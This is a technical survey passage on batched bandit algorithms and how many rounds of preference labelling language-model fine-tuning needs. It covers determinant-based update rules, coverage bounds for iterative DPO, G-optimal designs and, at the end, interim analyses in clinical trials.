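In practice, nobody knows the gap before collecting data. The method in *Efficient Pure Exploration in Adaptive Round model* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2019) doesn't need to know it, because it accepts any arm within a chosen margin ε of the best. It takes about 2 log\* n rounds. Half of these are used to retest promising arms with fresh pulls, because an arm with the highest average out of many has probably been lucky. This is arguably the more useful result, since most teams would accept a nearly best model.

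The guarantee is loose for small problems, though. For ten arms, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the proved limit is well over a million pulls. A textbook inequality shows that pulling all ten arms equally often in a single round gives the same guarantee with about 12,000 pulls in total. The method needs far fewer pulls in practice than its proof allows, but theorems like this one describe how the number of pulls grows, and a team with ten candidates can't use them to work out how many it will need.

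Finding the exact best arm without knowing the gap Δ takes more rounds. A learner can first assume that the gap is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, using four times as many pulls each time. If the true gap is 0.01, its guess first falls below the gap at the seventh step. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) achieves nearly the smallest possible number of pulls with about log(1/Δ) batches, and an earlier lower bound shows that this number of batches is close to the minimum for some problems.

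The same paper also shows that as the allowed chance of error approaches zero, three batches are enough on average, and the number of pulls is the best possible. This seems to contradict the first result, but near-certainty takes so many pulls that even a first batch that is a tiny share of the total can measure the gaps accurately. The learner then uses those measurements to decide how often to pull each arm. At a 5% chance of error, a first batch that accurate would use up much of the budget.

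A labelling team more often has a fixed budget than a target error rate. Sequential halving, the usual method for a fixed budget, splits the budget equally between stages and keeps the better half of the arms after each, so 16 candidates take four stages. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) adapts this method to batches of equal size. Under practical conditions, the batch version performs as well as the sequential one on the same budget. Equal batches do less harm here than when the goal is to minimize regret, because pulling a bad arm carries no extra penalty.

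### The price of not knowing how hard the problem is

In *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, Jiang and Ma (2025) measured how much worse a learner does when its batches are set without knowledge of the problem's difficulty. In their setting, the better of two arms depends on the context, as the better treatment might depend on a patient's age. The problem is harder when the two arms are nearly equal in many contexts.

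A learner that can update after every reward loses nothing by not knowing how hard the problem is, since it can stop exploring when it has enough evidence. A learner that works in batches has to guess how long the first batch should be. If the problem is easy, a long first batch wastes pulls, and if it is hard, a short one leaves the learner without enough evidence to plan the second.

Jiang and Ma proved that, for any fixed number of batches, not knowing the problem's difficulty in advance raises regret by a factor that grows as a power of T, compared with a learner that knows it. In a simple case with one contextual variable and a million pulls, the factor calculated from their formulas is about 28 with two batches, at least 4 with three and at least 2 with four, ignoring constants and logarithms. The penalty disappears once the number of batches reaches the order of log log T. The third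 and fourth batches therefore also give some protection against misjudging the problem when planning a schedule before seeing data.

### Few batches and little memory

A learner with few batches also has to remember what it found in them. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can carry only W bits of memory from one step to the next. With unlimited memory, about log log T batches are enough to keep worst-case regret near the minimum. If the learner sees each reward as it arrives, about log T bits of memory are enough. With both limits, the learner needs at least about K/W batches, even if it can use the data to choose when each batch ends.

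The proof compares the information the learner needs with the information it can carry between batches. To perform well in every case, the learner must learn something about each of the K arms, which takes about K bits. Only W bits can pass from one batch to the next, so M batches carry at most about M × W bits. One method that comes close to the minimum number of batches keeps a leading arm in memory and tests the others against it in small groups, using a few batches per group.

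With 10,000 arms and 20 bits of memory, the bound is about 500 batches, ignoring constants. Keeping a running average for every arm would avoid this requirement but take about 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. More memory can't make up for too few batches, though. In *Memory--Batch Tradeoffs in Lipschitz Bandits* (2026), which covers a continuous range of options, the lower bound for a given number of batches holds regardless of how much memory the learner has.

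A team that stores all its comparisons has ample memory in this sense. A team that discards old labels after each round and relies on the retrained model to retain the information in them has less reason to assume that a few rounds will be enough.

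## Can the data decide when to update the policy?

Letting the data decide when a batch ends helps little with separate arms, but it can help more when options share features. The learner can measure how much information it has gathered since the last update and update again once it has enough. With ten features, the best-known rule for doing this needs at most about 130 updates over 100,000 choices. With a thousand features, the guaranteed maximum is thousands of updates, so it doesn't help in planning rounds of human labels, though the idea behind the rule may still be useful.

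### Measuring information with a determinant

In a linear bandit, d numbers called features describe each option, and the option's average reward is a weighted sum of them:

average reward = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

The learner sees the features but not the weights θ. For a chatbot's answers, the features might include length, formality and whether the answer cites a source. Once the learner has a fair estimate of each weight, it can predict the reward of an answer that nobody has rated. In the contextual version, the options change at every step, just as the possible answers change with each new prompt.

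The learner keeps track of what it has tried in a d × d matrix:

V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

The sum runs over all the options chosen so far, x xᵀ is the table of pairwise products of an option's features, and λ is a small constant that keeps V usable before there are any data.

Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the learner has tried 99 options with features (1, 0). V then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 100. Trying another (1, 0) would raise the determinant to 101, while trying a (0, 1) would raise it to 200. The determinant grows faster when the learner tries something new than when it repeats itself.

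The weights that fit the data reasonably well form an ellipsoid around the best estimate, whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det V), apart from a factor that changes slowly. Doubling the determinant therefore shrinks the volume by about 29%. V depends only on the features of the chosen options, not their rewards, so a labelling team could calculate it before the labels come back.

### The rarely-switching rule

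Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, started from a method that always picks the option with the highest reward under any weights in the ellipsoid. Recalculating those weights at every step is expensive. In their rarely-switching version, the learner does so only when

det V now > (1 + C) × det V at the last update

and otherwise keeps choosing by the old weights. The constant C sets how long it waits. They wanted to save computation, not rounds of data collection, and in a simulation with two features they got similar regret with about 350 times less of it.

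The maximum number of updates follows from how large the determinant can get. If every feature vector has length at most 1:

1. The determinant starts at λ^d.
2. Each choice adds at most 1 to the sum of V's diagonal entries, so after T choices that sum is at most λd + T.
3. The diagonal sum equals the sum of V's d eigenvalues, and the determinant is their product. For a given sum, the product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so the determinant is at most (λ + T/d)^d.
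4. Each update requires growth by a factor of more than 1 + C, so after m updates the determinant is more than (1 + C)^m × λ^d.

Combining the last two steps gives

m ≤ d ln(1 + T/(λd)) / ln(1 + C)

While the learner waits to update its policy, it acts on outdated estimates, which can increase its regret. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that if the determinant has grown by a factor of at most 1 + C, the information in any single direction has grown by at most the same factor. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of information, so the old estimates are at most √(1 + C) times as uncertain as fresh ones would be, and the main part of the regret bound rises by that factor.

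The table applies both formulas with λ = 1.

| C | Most updates, d = 10, T = 100,000 | Most updates, d = 1,000, T = 200,000 | Regret bound multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 7,651 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 40 | 2,303 | 3.2 |
| 99 | 20 | 1,152 | 10 |
| 9,999 | 10 | 576 | 100 |

Even with ten features, cutting the updates to ten makes the guarantee a hundred times weaker. With a thousand features and C = 1, a team that made the maximum number of updates would retrain after every 26 labels on average. A thousand features is modest for a language model. The last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 4,096, for which the bound is about 23,000 updates.

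If the chosen options spread evenly over all ten directions, half of the 133 updates for ten features come in the first 990 choices, when nearly everything is new to the learner. Later, the learner waits until its data have grown by about 7% before each update, so the last waits are several thousand choices long. A team could make the count less daunting by replacing the early updates with a single batch of 1,000 labels, but about 66 updates would remain.

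The regret penalty also overstates the loss when the data is evenly spread. With ten features and C = 9, the information in each direction grows by only 26% between updates, so the old estimates are at most 12% more uncertain than fresh ones. The full factor of 3.2 applies only if all the new information is about one direction.

### When prompts come from a fixed distribution

The determinant rule works whatever order the options arrive in, even if an adversary picks them to make learning as hard as possible. Most of its updates are needed to guard against that adversary. Ruan, Yang and Zhou (2020) proved in *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* that in the adversarial case any learner needs at least about d log T / log(d log T) policy switches to keep regret near the minimum. Their proof divides the T steps into stages with different options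 in each, so what the learner found out earlier doesn't settle what to do next.

If the sets of options are instead independent draws from one fixed distribution, about log log T batches are enough, because the data from one batch are then representative of the choices in the next. As in successive elimination, Ruan and colleagues' learner drops options that look clearly worse, but it decides which to drop separately for each new set, using the estimates from all earlier batches. With 100,000 choices, their simplest version uses five batches, ending after about 316, 5,600, 23,700, 48,700 and 100,000 choices.

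| Options on offer | Batches or updates needed | With d = 10 and T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, batch ends fixed in advance | Between √T and √(dT) | 316 to 1,000, ignoring constants |
| Adversarial, learner decides when to update | About d log T | At most 133 with C = 1 |
| Independent draws from one distribution | About log log T | 5 |

The number of features, d, doesn't affect the last row, but regret still grows at least as fast as √d. With 200,000 choices, the same schedule would again have five batches, but the first would have only 447 choices, too few to estimate a thousand weights.

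Ruan and colleagues' full method also needs a lot of computation to choose which options to explore. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (Yu and Oh, 2026) removes this step by letting the learner do more between updates. The learner still learns from rewards only at the end of each interval, but it updates V throughout, because features are available immediately. While exploring, it picks the surviving option whose features V covers least. Yu and Oh's formula gives eight intervals for 10,000 choices, whereas the determinant rule with C = 1 could make up to 55 updates with five features and about 250 with thirty. In simulations of that length, their method had lower regret than the determinant rule in all four settings, though the determinant rule ran faster.

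A labelling team could divide the work the same way. While raters label a round, software can keep choosing the pairs of answers least like those already chosen, without retraining any model.

Whether a team can count on so few updates depends on where its prompts and answers come from. Prompts drawn at random from a fixed pool meet the condition, but Meta's did not, because its annotators moved to harder prompts as Llama 2 improved. Yu and Oh relax the condition somewhat. Roughly, they require each interval to resemble the next, and new options can't depend on what happened in the current interval or the one before.

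Answers are harder to handle than prompts. In a contextual bandit, the set of options includes the candidate answers as well as the prompt. A language model writes its own candidates, so the options change after each round of training even if the prompts don't. The result would apply if one fixed model wrote all the candidates, but the policy could then only learn to choose among that model's answers. Treating every possible answer as an option also formally satisfies the condition, since that set depends only on the prompt. But this brings back the coverage problem, because it assumes that the learner can find and test answers that the current policy almost never writes.

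### Does the rule work with neural networks?

Few rewards are linear in features that someone can write down. *Batched Neural Bandits* (Gu, Karbasi and colleagues, 2021) extends the determinant rule to a neural network that predicts the reward. It replaces an option's features with the gradient of the network's prediction, which measures how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly.

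A network can have billions of weights, so using their number as d would make the bound useless. Gu and colleagues instead use an effective dimension, which is small if the gradients of the options lie mostly along a few directions. The effective dimension can also be small in the linear case. If the answers vary in only 10 of 1,000 directions, the bound for 200,000 labels and C = 1 falls from 7,651 updates to 143. The effective dimension of a language model's answers therefore matters at least as much as the model's size, but 143 rounds is still far too many for a labelling team.

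They tested the method on 2,000 examples from a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, using a small two-layer network. Every version that timed its batches by the determinant beat every version with equal batches, and one with 40 adaptive batches beat one with 250 equal ones. The 40-batch version started a new batch only after the determinant had grown by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. In theory, its regret bound could be about three million times worse, so the guarantee is of very little use for predicting how the rule performs in practice.

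Equal batches are a weak baseline, though, as the last section showed, and Gu and colleagues didn't test a fixed schedule with growing batches. *Rarely-switching linear bandits* (2019) makes a somewhat fairer comparison, using a fixed schedule whose number of updates grew as the square root of the number of choices. That schedule made more updates than the adaptive rules and still had higher regret.

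The evidence from larger problems is less favourable. *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) compared several update rules on 56 Atari games, six robot-control tasks and a simulation of sepsis treatment. One copy of the policy collected data while another trained on them, and the rule determined when the trained copy replaced the one collecting data. Replacing it every 1,000 steps was hard to beat, and largely outperformed the rules based on information.

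This was not a clean test of the determinant rule. Xu and colleagues couldn't calculate the determinant accurately enough on complex problems, so they updated the policy when V's smallest eigenvalue doubled instead. They also built V from random projections of the raw game states rather than from features the network had learned, so a poor result may reflect poor features.

The best rule overall also used learned features, but in a different way. It passed a sample of recent states through two copies of the network, the one in training and the one collecting data, and compared the activations in their last hidden layers. It updated the data-collecting copy once the average similarity fell below a threshold. Unlike the determinant, which measures how much the data have grown, this similarity measures how far the two policies have diverged.

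Most reinforcement learning systems still don't limit how often they update the policy. Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that about log T policy switches are enough in theory under certain conditions, while current algorithms make almost one per sample. Switching policies is easy in a video game, so researchers there have had little reason to do it less often.

### What could replace the determinant in a language model?

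The most natural substitute comes from the reward model. Its last layer turns an answer's features, φ, into a score by taking a weighted sum, so at that point the model is linear. For Bradley-Terry labels, the counterpart of V is the Fisher information matrix:

Σ p(1 − p) (φ_A − φ_B)(φ_A − φ_B)ᵀ

Here p is the predicted probability that the rater prefers answer A to answer B. A pair adds little information if the two answers have nearly the same features, or if the rater's choice is almost certain, which makes p(1 − p) small. It is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.05 when p is 95%.

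*Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the determinant of this matrix to choose which pairs raters should label. *DOG-DPO* (2026) uses a similar determinant to pick a subset of existing preference pairs before training. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses such a determinant to decide when a language model's next round should start.

A team that wanted to try this would need to use the same features for every determinant it compares. Retraining the reward model changes φ, so determinants from before and after retraining aren't comparable. The team could recalculate the matrix for all its old pairs with the new features, which requires no new labels, or take the features from a separate model that never changes.

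It would also need a much higher threshold than the theory recommends. One option is to wait until the determinant has grown by a factor of 2^d, meaning the information in a typical direction has doubled. With 1,000 features, 200,000 labels and λ = 1, that allows at most seven updates. If the data were evenly spread, the updates would come after 1,000, 3,000, 7,000, 15,000, 31,000, 63,000 and 127,000 labels. The formal guarantee is worthless at this threshold, because the penalty √(2^1000) is about 10^150. But with evenly spread data, the old estimates would never be more than about 1.4 times as uncertain as fresh ones.

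Those update times follow a doubling pattern, which a team could write down in advance without calculating any determinant. Calculating the determinant helps when information arrives unevenly. Suppose a vendor delivers 10,000 labels a week. If one week's answers closely resemble the previous week's, the determinant grows slowly, and retraining would probably change little. If the team has just added medical prompts, or the latest policy's responses have begun to include follow-up questions, the same number of labels might justify immediate retraining. So the team should start a new round when the data have become informative enough, rather than every week.

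Slow growth is ambiguous for a language model, however. In a linear bandit, it means the current policy is still nearly as good as an updated one, so the learner can safely wait. In preference collection, it can also mean that raters have already seen most of the kinds of answers the current policy produces. Waiting would waste labels, and retraining might be the only way to get new kinds of answers. A team could tell the two cases apart by training a trial policy on its existing labels and sampling some answers from it. If those answers fall in directions that the matrix covers poorly, the next round should start.

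A team could also stop optimising and collect new labels once the policy's KL divergence from the one that generated the last batch passes a limit. This trigger is closer to the rule that did best in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and it targets overoptimisation more directly than the determinant does. Disagreement among several reward models on the new policy's answers, which Asghari and colleagues used to choose pairs, could serve the same purpose.

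All of these signals except the KL divergence depend on the reward model's features. If the features don't distinguish a confident false answer from a confident true one, labels on such answers add almost nothing to the determinant, and a team relying on the determinant alone would not know it needed another round.

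## Do few-round guarantees hold for preference fine-tuning?

In a simplified version of preference fine-tuning, a few rounds are enough, and the second and third bring nearly all the benefit. But the proofs assume that someone already knows which features of an answer matter. They also assume a first round large enough to make up for good answers that the starting model rarely writes, and collecting that round could be very expensive for a language model.

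### The simplified setting

The most relevant results come from Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They analyse DPO repeated over several rounds, with each round training only on the labels just collected. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the policy has a form called linear softmax:

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(θ · φ(x,y))

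Here φ(x,y) lists d features of an answer, as in a linear bandit, and the weights θ set how strongly the policy favours each feature. The starting model has θ = 0. The target θ\* gives the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and lies within distance R of the start.

The error ε is the distance between the final weights and θ\*. The KL divergence between the final policy and the target is then at most ε². So these guarantees are about the final policy's error, not cumulative regret.

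A comparison is informative about a feature only if the two answers differ in it. Kim and colleagues therefore measure coverage by dividing each feature's variance under the target by its variance in the labelled answers. For example, the medical chatbot asks a follow-up question 0.1% of the time. If the target asks one half the time, the variances are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the target and 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001 for the chatbot, so the ratio is about 250. Once the chatbot asks 5% of the time, the ratio falls to about 5. The coverage number C is the largest such ratio over all combinations of features and all policies within R of the target, so a higher C means worse coverage.

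### What a single round costs

If all the labelled answers come from the starting model, then in the worst case any training method needs at least about

C/ε²

labels. In the hard case behind this bound, the target spreads its probability almost evenly over many answers, but the starting model nearly always writes the same one. Raters mostly see that answer compared with itself, and only about one label in C reveals anything about a given rare answer. Estimating a preference to within ε takes about 1/ε² informative labels, so the two factors multiply.

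Earlier proofs, which Kim and colleagues cite, show that even a learner with unlimited rounds needs about C labels in the worst case, just to come across the good answers. More rounds can't remove the need for these labels, but they can keep C from multiplying the number of labels needed for precision.

### How one round improves the next

Suppose the policy that wrote the answers is at distance r from the target, and C(r) is the coverage number at that distance. If the KL penalty β is about 1/R, which keeps rewards on a scale of about 1, training on n labels brings the policy to a new distance of roughly

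r_new = √(C(r) × R²/n)

This leaves out constants, logarithms and the number of features. The proof has four steps:

1. DPO learns to predict raters' choices on pairs like the labelled ones, with a squared error that shrinks as 1/n.
2. Accurate predictions pin down the weights of features that varied in the labelled answers.
3. The coverage number limits how much larger the error can be on the features that vary under the target.
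4. The new policy is closer to the target, so its answers cover the target better. If two policies are a distance r apart, their probabilities for any answer differ by a factor of at most e^(2r).

For example, suppose R = 5, C = 1,000, the coverage number grows exponentially with distance, and we buy 2,500 labels per round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage number before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
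| 1 | 5.00 | 1,000 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

The first round leaves the policy far from the target, but it makes each label in the second round much more informative. With only 1,000 labels, the formula would give a distance of 5 after the first round, which is no progress. The number of labels in each round therefore has to exceed a threshold somewhat above C. Above that threshold, each round shrinks the distance by at least a constant factor, so the number of rounds grows only as ln(R/ε). For an error of 0.1, that is ln 50, or about four.

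According to Kim and colleagues, on-policy rounds need a total of about R²/ε² or C × ln(R/ε) labels, whichever is larger. In this example those are 2,500 and 3,900, so the total is about 4,000 labels, compared with 100,000 for one round. But their formula omits logarithmic factors, and four equal rounds of 2,500 labels add up to 10,000.

### How few rounds would do?

The same formula gives the number of labels needed to reach an error of 0.1 with a fixed number of equal rounds. The single-round figures are the lower bound C/ε².

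| Rounds | Total labels, C = 1,000 | Total labels, C = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 100,000 | At least 10,000,000 |
| 2 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 3 | 13,000 | 420,000 |
| 4 | 12,200 | 426,000 |
| 5 | 14,400 | 506,000 |

Adding a second round saves the most labels, and adding a third then cuts the total by more than half. Later rounds barely reduce the total or even increase it, partly because the method discards old labels. A team that pooled its labels across rounds would probably not need more of them with five rounds than with four.

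How many labels the extra rounds save depends on the precision the team needs. A policy's loss in penalised reward is β times its KL divergence from the target. With β at 0.2, an error of 0.1 lowers that reward by at most 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 points. A reward gap of that size would move a win rate from 50% to 50.05%, which is too little to notice. An error of 0.5 lowers the reward by at most 0.05 points, or about one percentage point of win rate. At that precision, the lower bound for one round is only 4,000 labels, and the formula for several rounds gives 2,300. So if a team can pass the coverage threshold and doesn't need a nearly perfect policy, this theory gives it much less reason to run extra rounds.

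These figures are useful for comparing schedules but not for setting budgets. With ten features, C = 1,000 and a 5% chance of failure, the constants in Kim and colleagues' proof require about 35 billion labels per round just to pass the threshold, and real training presumably needs far fewer.

### Large first and last rounds

If every round collects the same number of labels, the middle rounds collect more than they need. The number of labels needed to shrink the remaining distance r by a given factor is proportional to C(r)/r², which is large at the start, when poor coverage makes C(r) large, and again at the end, when r is small.

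Kim and colleagues therefore propose a large first round, progressively smaller middle rounds, and a large final round. If the coverage number falls quickly enough as the policy approaches the target, the total data collected is about the size of the first and last rounds combined. The number of rounds then grows with ln R instead of ln(R/ε), because the last round alone provides the final precision.

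With C = 100,000, for example, rounds of about 200,000, 21,500, 6,900 and 10,000 labels reach an error of 0.1. They add up to 238,000 labels, compared with 426,000 for four equal rounds. With C = 1,000, uneven rounds save only about a quarter of the labels. But a team doesn't know its coverage number in advance, and if it makes the first round too small, the theory no longer guarantees any improvement.

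Meta started small with Llama 2. That gives a team time to train raters and fix its instructions, a benefit this theory ignores.

### Two rounds with a G-optimal design

Kim and colleagues can remove C from the bound altogether by changing which answers raters see. They use a G-optimal design, which sets how often to sample each option so that the least certain prediction is as certain as possible. A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 states that, for the best design,

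max φᵀ M⁻¹ φ = d

where M is the average of φφᵀ over the sampled options. The uncertainty of the worst prediction therefore depends only on the number of features. The same design also maximises the determinant of M, the quantity behind the rule for deciding when to update.

Suppose answers come in ten types, each with its own feature, and the starting model writes the first type 99% of the time. The G-optimal design samples each type 10% of the time, regardless of how likely the model is to write it.

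Preference labels need a modified design because they only compare answers to the same prompt. For each prompt, Kim and colleagues first find the best distribution over answers, with features measured relative to their average for that prompt. They then choose how often to use each prompt. This construction guarantees a maximum of d² instead of d, and they don't know whether a better one exists.

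In each of two rounds, half the answers come from the current policy and half from the design, which the team can compute before buying any labels. The design's half of round one makes every prediction roughly right, so the new policy covers the target well. The policy's half of round two then provides precision where the target puts its probability. Each round needs about

dR²/ε²

labels, however poor the starting model's coverage. With ten features, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 25,000 per round. The on-policy totals above leave out the number of features, so the two aren't directly comparable.

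The guarantee applies only when ε is below about 1/d, because making every prediction roughly right already takes about d³R² labels. With a thousand features, that is 25 billion labels.

The second round isn't strictly necessary. The proof's inequalities imply that one round of answers from the design could reach the same error with about d² times as many labels, or 100 times as many with ten features. The lower bound for one round applies only when the starting model writes the answers, so it doesn't contradict this.

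### Kim and colleagues' experiments

Kim and colleagues didn't test the G-optimal design on a language model. Their experiments compared ordinary on-policy training with training on a fixed dataset, using reward models in place of human raters.

In the first, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and used a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the rater. Over five repetitions, five iterations of on-policy DPO clearly beat five passes over the first iteration's data. The model trained on the fixed data levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

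The second experiment used Llama 3 8B, prompts from UltraFeedback, and another reward model as the rater. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| DPO, three passes over fixed data | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, one iteration | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, two iterations | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, three iterations | 45.4% |

The gains from the three on-policy iterations were 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points. These shrinking gains are consistent with the rapid convergence the theory predicts, but also with most other explanations. Only the on-policy version received new labels at each iteration, so these results don't separate the effect of fresh answers from that of more labels.

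Another comparison shows how extra rounds can do harm. REBEL, a method that trains on differences in reward-model scores, measures its KL penalty from the previous round's policy. If every step worked perfectly, K rounds would produce

π_K ∝ π_ref × exp(K × reward/β)

so each round pushes the policy further towards the highest-scoring answers. With β at 1, a one-point lead in reward would give the usual 73-to-27 split after one round, but 99 to 1 after five. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% after three iterations and fell to 42.9% after five. Kim and colleagues corrected for the reward that earlier rounds had already built into the policy, and their version was still improving at the fifth iteration, when it reached 44.1%.

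Kim and colleagues also prove a faster convergence rate for methods like these, which learn from scores, because scores have no labelling noise. But the final error can't fall below the reward model's error, however often the policy generates new answers.

### Why other theories need more rounds

Xiong and colleagues proved a guarantee for a similar setting, and the number of rounds it requires grows roughly as d log d, where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants, that is about 23 rounds for ten features and 6,900 for a thousand. Each round needs about d/ε² labels, multiplied by a factor that depends on the range of rewards, where ε is now the loss in penalised reward.

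Their method uses two policies to write the answers. The main policy makes the best use of the labels so far. The second, called the enhancer, explores answers whose quality relative to the main policy's is most uncertain, without moving too far from the main policy. Each round targets the largest remaining uncertainty, and with d features, large uncertainties can turn up in only about d log d rounds. A G-optimal design explores all d directions in the same round, so Kim and colleagues need only two rounds.

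The guarantee also covers only the best policy from any round, which may not be the policy from the last round. A team using this method would have to evaluate the model from every round and keep the best.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, extended the approach to preferences that no single score can describe. The number of rounds needed again grows with the complexity of what the learner has to learn. In practice, they ran three rounds, far fewer than such theorems usually require, and used a simulated rater to provide the labels. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model reached a win rate of 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.4% for the best version trained on fixed data.

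Some guarantees need hundreds of updates. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that trains a policy against itself, rewarding each behaviour by how often it beats the policy's other behaviours. Raters can label in batches, but the guarantee covers only batches smaller than about √T, where T is the total number of comparisons. For 100,000 comparisons, that means more than about 316 updates. The analysis allows preferences to be cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A), and the behaviours used for comparison change whenever the policy does. It doesn't prove that fewer updates would fail.

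Other methods update after every label. The one in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a single comparison, refits the reward model and policy, and repeats. Its cumulative regret is about √T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) lowers this to about log T by using the KL penalty. Its learner samples from whichever policy looks best on current estimates, without deliberate exploration.

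This works because the penalty keeps every possible target within a bounded probability ratio of the starting model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model. With β at 0.1, that limit is about 22,000, so coverage can still be very poor when the penalty is weak.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* also shows that a fixed dataset with good coverage needs only about 1/ε labels. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' 1/ε² because the two papers define ε differently. In *Greedy Sampling*, ε is again the loss in penalised reward, which is proportional to the KL divergence, while Kim and colleagues' ε is a distance whose square limits the KL divergence.

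*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) offers a more useful comparison for choosing the number of rounds. Under its assumptions, greedy sampling has regret of about (log T)². A learner that explores first and then commits to one policy has regret of about √T, without a penalty that grows as a power of the number of features. For 100,000 comparisons, these come to about 130 and 320 if one ignores constants and the strength of the KL penalty, so updating only once adds fairly little regret.

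All of these results treat a complete answer as one choice. In a long conversation, or when a model works as an agent, early choices affect the situations it meets later. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) proves that in problems of this kind with d known features, a learner limited to a polynomial number of queries in d needs at least about log log d batches. No fixed number of batches is therefore enough for every d, whereas a linear bandit needs only one well-designed batch. But log log d grows so slowly that it is only about 3 for a billion features.

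### Which failures add labels?

Poor coverage mostly increases the number of labels needed. In the example above, making the coverage number 100 times as large raised the number of labels needed for three rounds from 13,000 to 420,000, but a fourth round still didn't help.

In a real language model, coverage could be much worse. Kim and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. In their setting, a β of 0.1 corresponds to R = 10, which puts the general limit on the coverage number at e^20, or nearly 500 million. Ye and colleagues report that in Anthropic's early training, answers became more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as likely on average. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two sizes of Google's Gemma model, so borrowing answers from a related model doesn't guarantee good coverage.

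These figures probably overstate the problem, because the probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If each of 500 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 40 billion times as likely, though its tone and content may hardly differ from what the starting model usually writes. Coverage of the features that raters care about could be far better, but nobody has measured it for a large human-labelled pipeline.

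A team that can't collect enough labels for the first round could take smaller steps, which would require fewer labels but more rounds. It could use a stronger KL penalty to train an intermediate policy, then collect new labels on that policy's answers. If the coverage number grows exponentially with distance and is 100,000 at distance 5, it is about 316 at distance 2.5. Xiong and colleagues use the same idea to sample from a distant target policy when the reward model is fixed. In their example, direct sampling accepts about one answer in 22,000, while sampling through intermediate policies accepts more than a third at each step. Kim and colleagues don't analyse this approach for human labels.

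Fine-tuning also needs more labels when comparisons are very one-sided, because each comparison then carries little information. Kim and colleagues' bound on the number of labels contains the factor e^(4βR), which is about 55 when βR is 1 and about 160,000 when it is 3.

### Which failures add rounds?

The two-round guarantee depends on computing the design for every prompt and possible answer. That is feasible for a short list of candidate answers, but a language model can write more answers than anyone could list. Even a team that knew which combination of features it wanted would still need a way to generate an answer with them. Without the design, the team needs on-policy rounds again, whose number grows as ln(R/ε), and poor coverage is a problem again. Sampling from several different models is a rough substitute, with no guarantee.

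Features that change during training also add rounds. Kim and colleagues assume that the features φ stay fixed, but retraining a neural network changes them. A design that covered all the old features may leave gaps in the new ones, and filling those gaps takes another round.

Changing preferences also require more rounds. If a team revises its guidelines after the second round, the finished policy matches the old guidelines, and the team needs at least one more round to correct it.

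Cyclic preferences could add many more rounds. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three answers, where raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, always prefer B to C, and always prefer C to A. No set of scores fits this pattern, so more labels for the same reward model won't help. The best compromise is to give A and B five-twelfths of the time each and C one-sixth of the time, so that no answer wins more than half its comparisons against the mixture. They suggest that ordinary methods might reach this compromise on average if they collected new labels on the current model's answers and updated the reward model often enough.

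It isn't clear how common such cycles are in preference data. Ye and colleagues cite the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models as possible evidence that a single score can't capture human preferences. But InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so ordinary disagreement could explain most of the errors.

If the features leave out something that raters care about, Kim and colleagues' guarantee includes an extra error that neither more rounds nor more labels will reduce.

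## How do clinical trials decide when to look at their data?

A bandit learner uses each batch to choose what to try next, but most clinical trials check their data partway through only to decide whether to stop or continue. Statisticians call each check an interim analysis, or look. If a treatment works as well as hoped, one well-timed look reduces the number of patients needed by about two thirds as much as six looks would, and two looks by more than four fifths as much. But a trial that looks more than once needs stronger evidence than one that tests its data only at the end.

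### Why repeated testing misleads

A trial that compares a treatment with a control usually uses a test statistic, Z, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. If the treatment does nothing, Z still falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time by chance. Researchers who treat such values as proof of a difference therefore accept a 5% false-positive rate.

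That rate applies to a single test. If the researchers test halfway through and again at the end, and stop whenever Z passes 1.96 in either direction, the rate rises to about 8%. It is about 14% with five equally spaced tests and about 25% with twenty.

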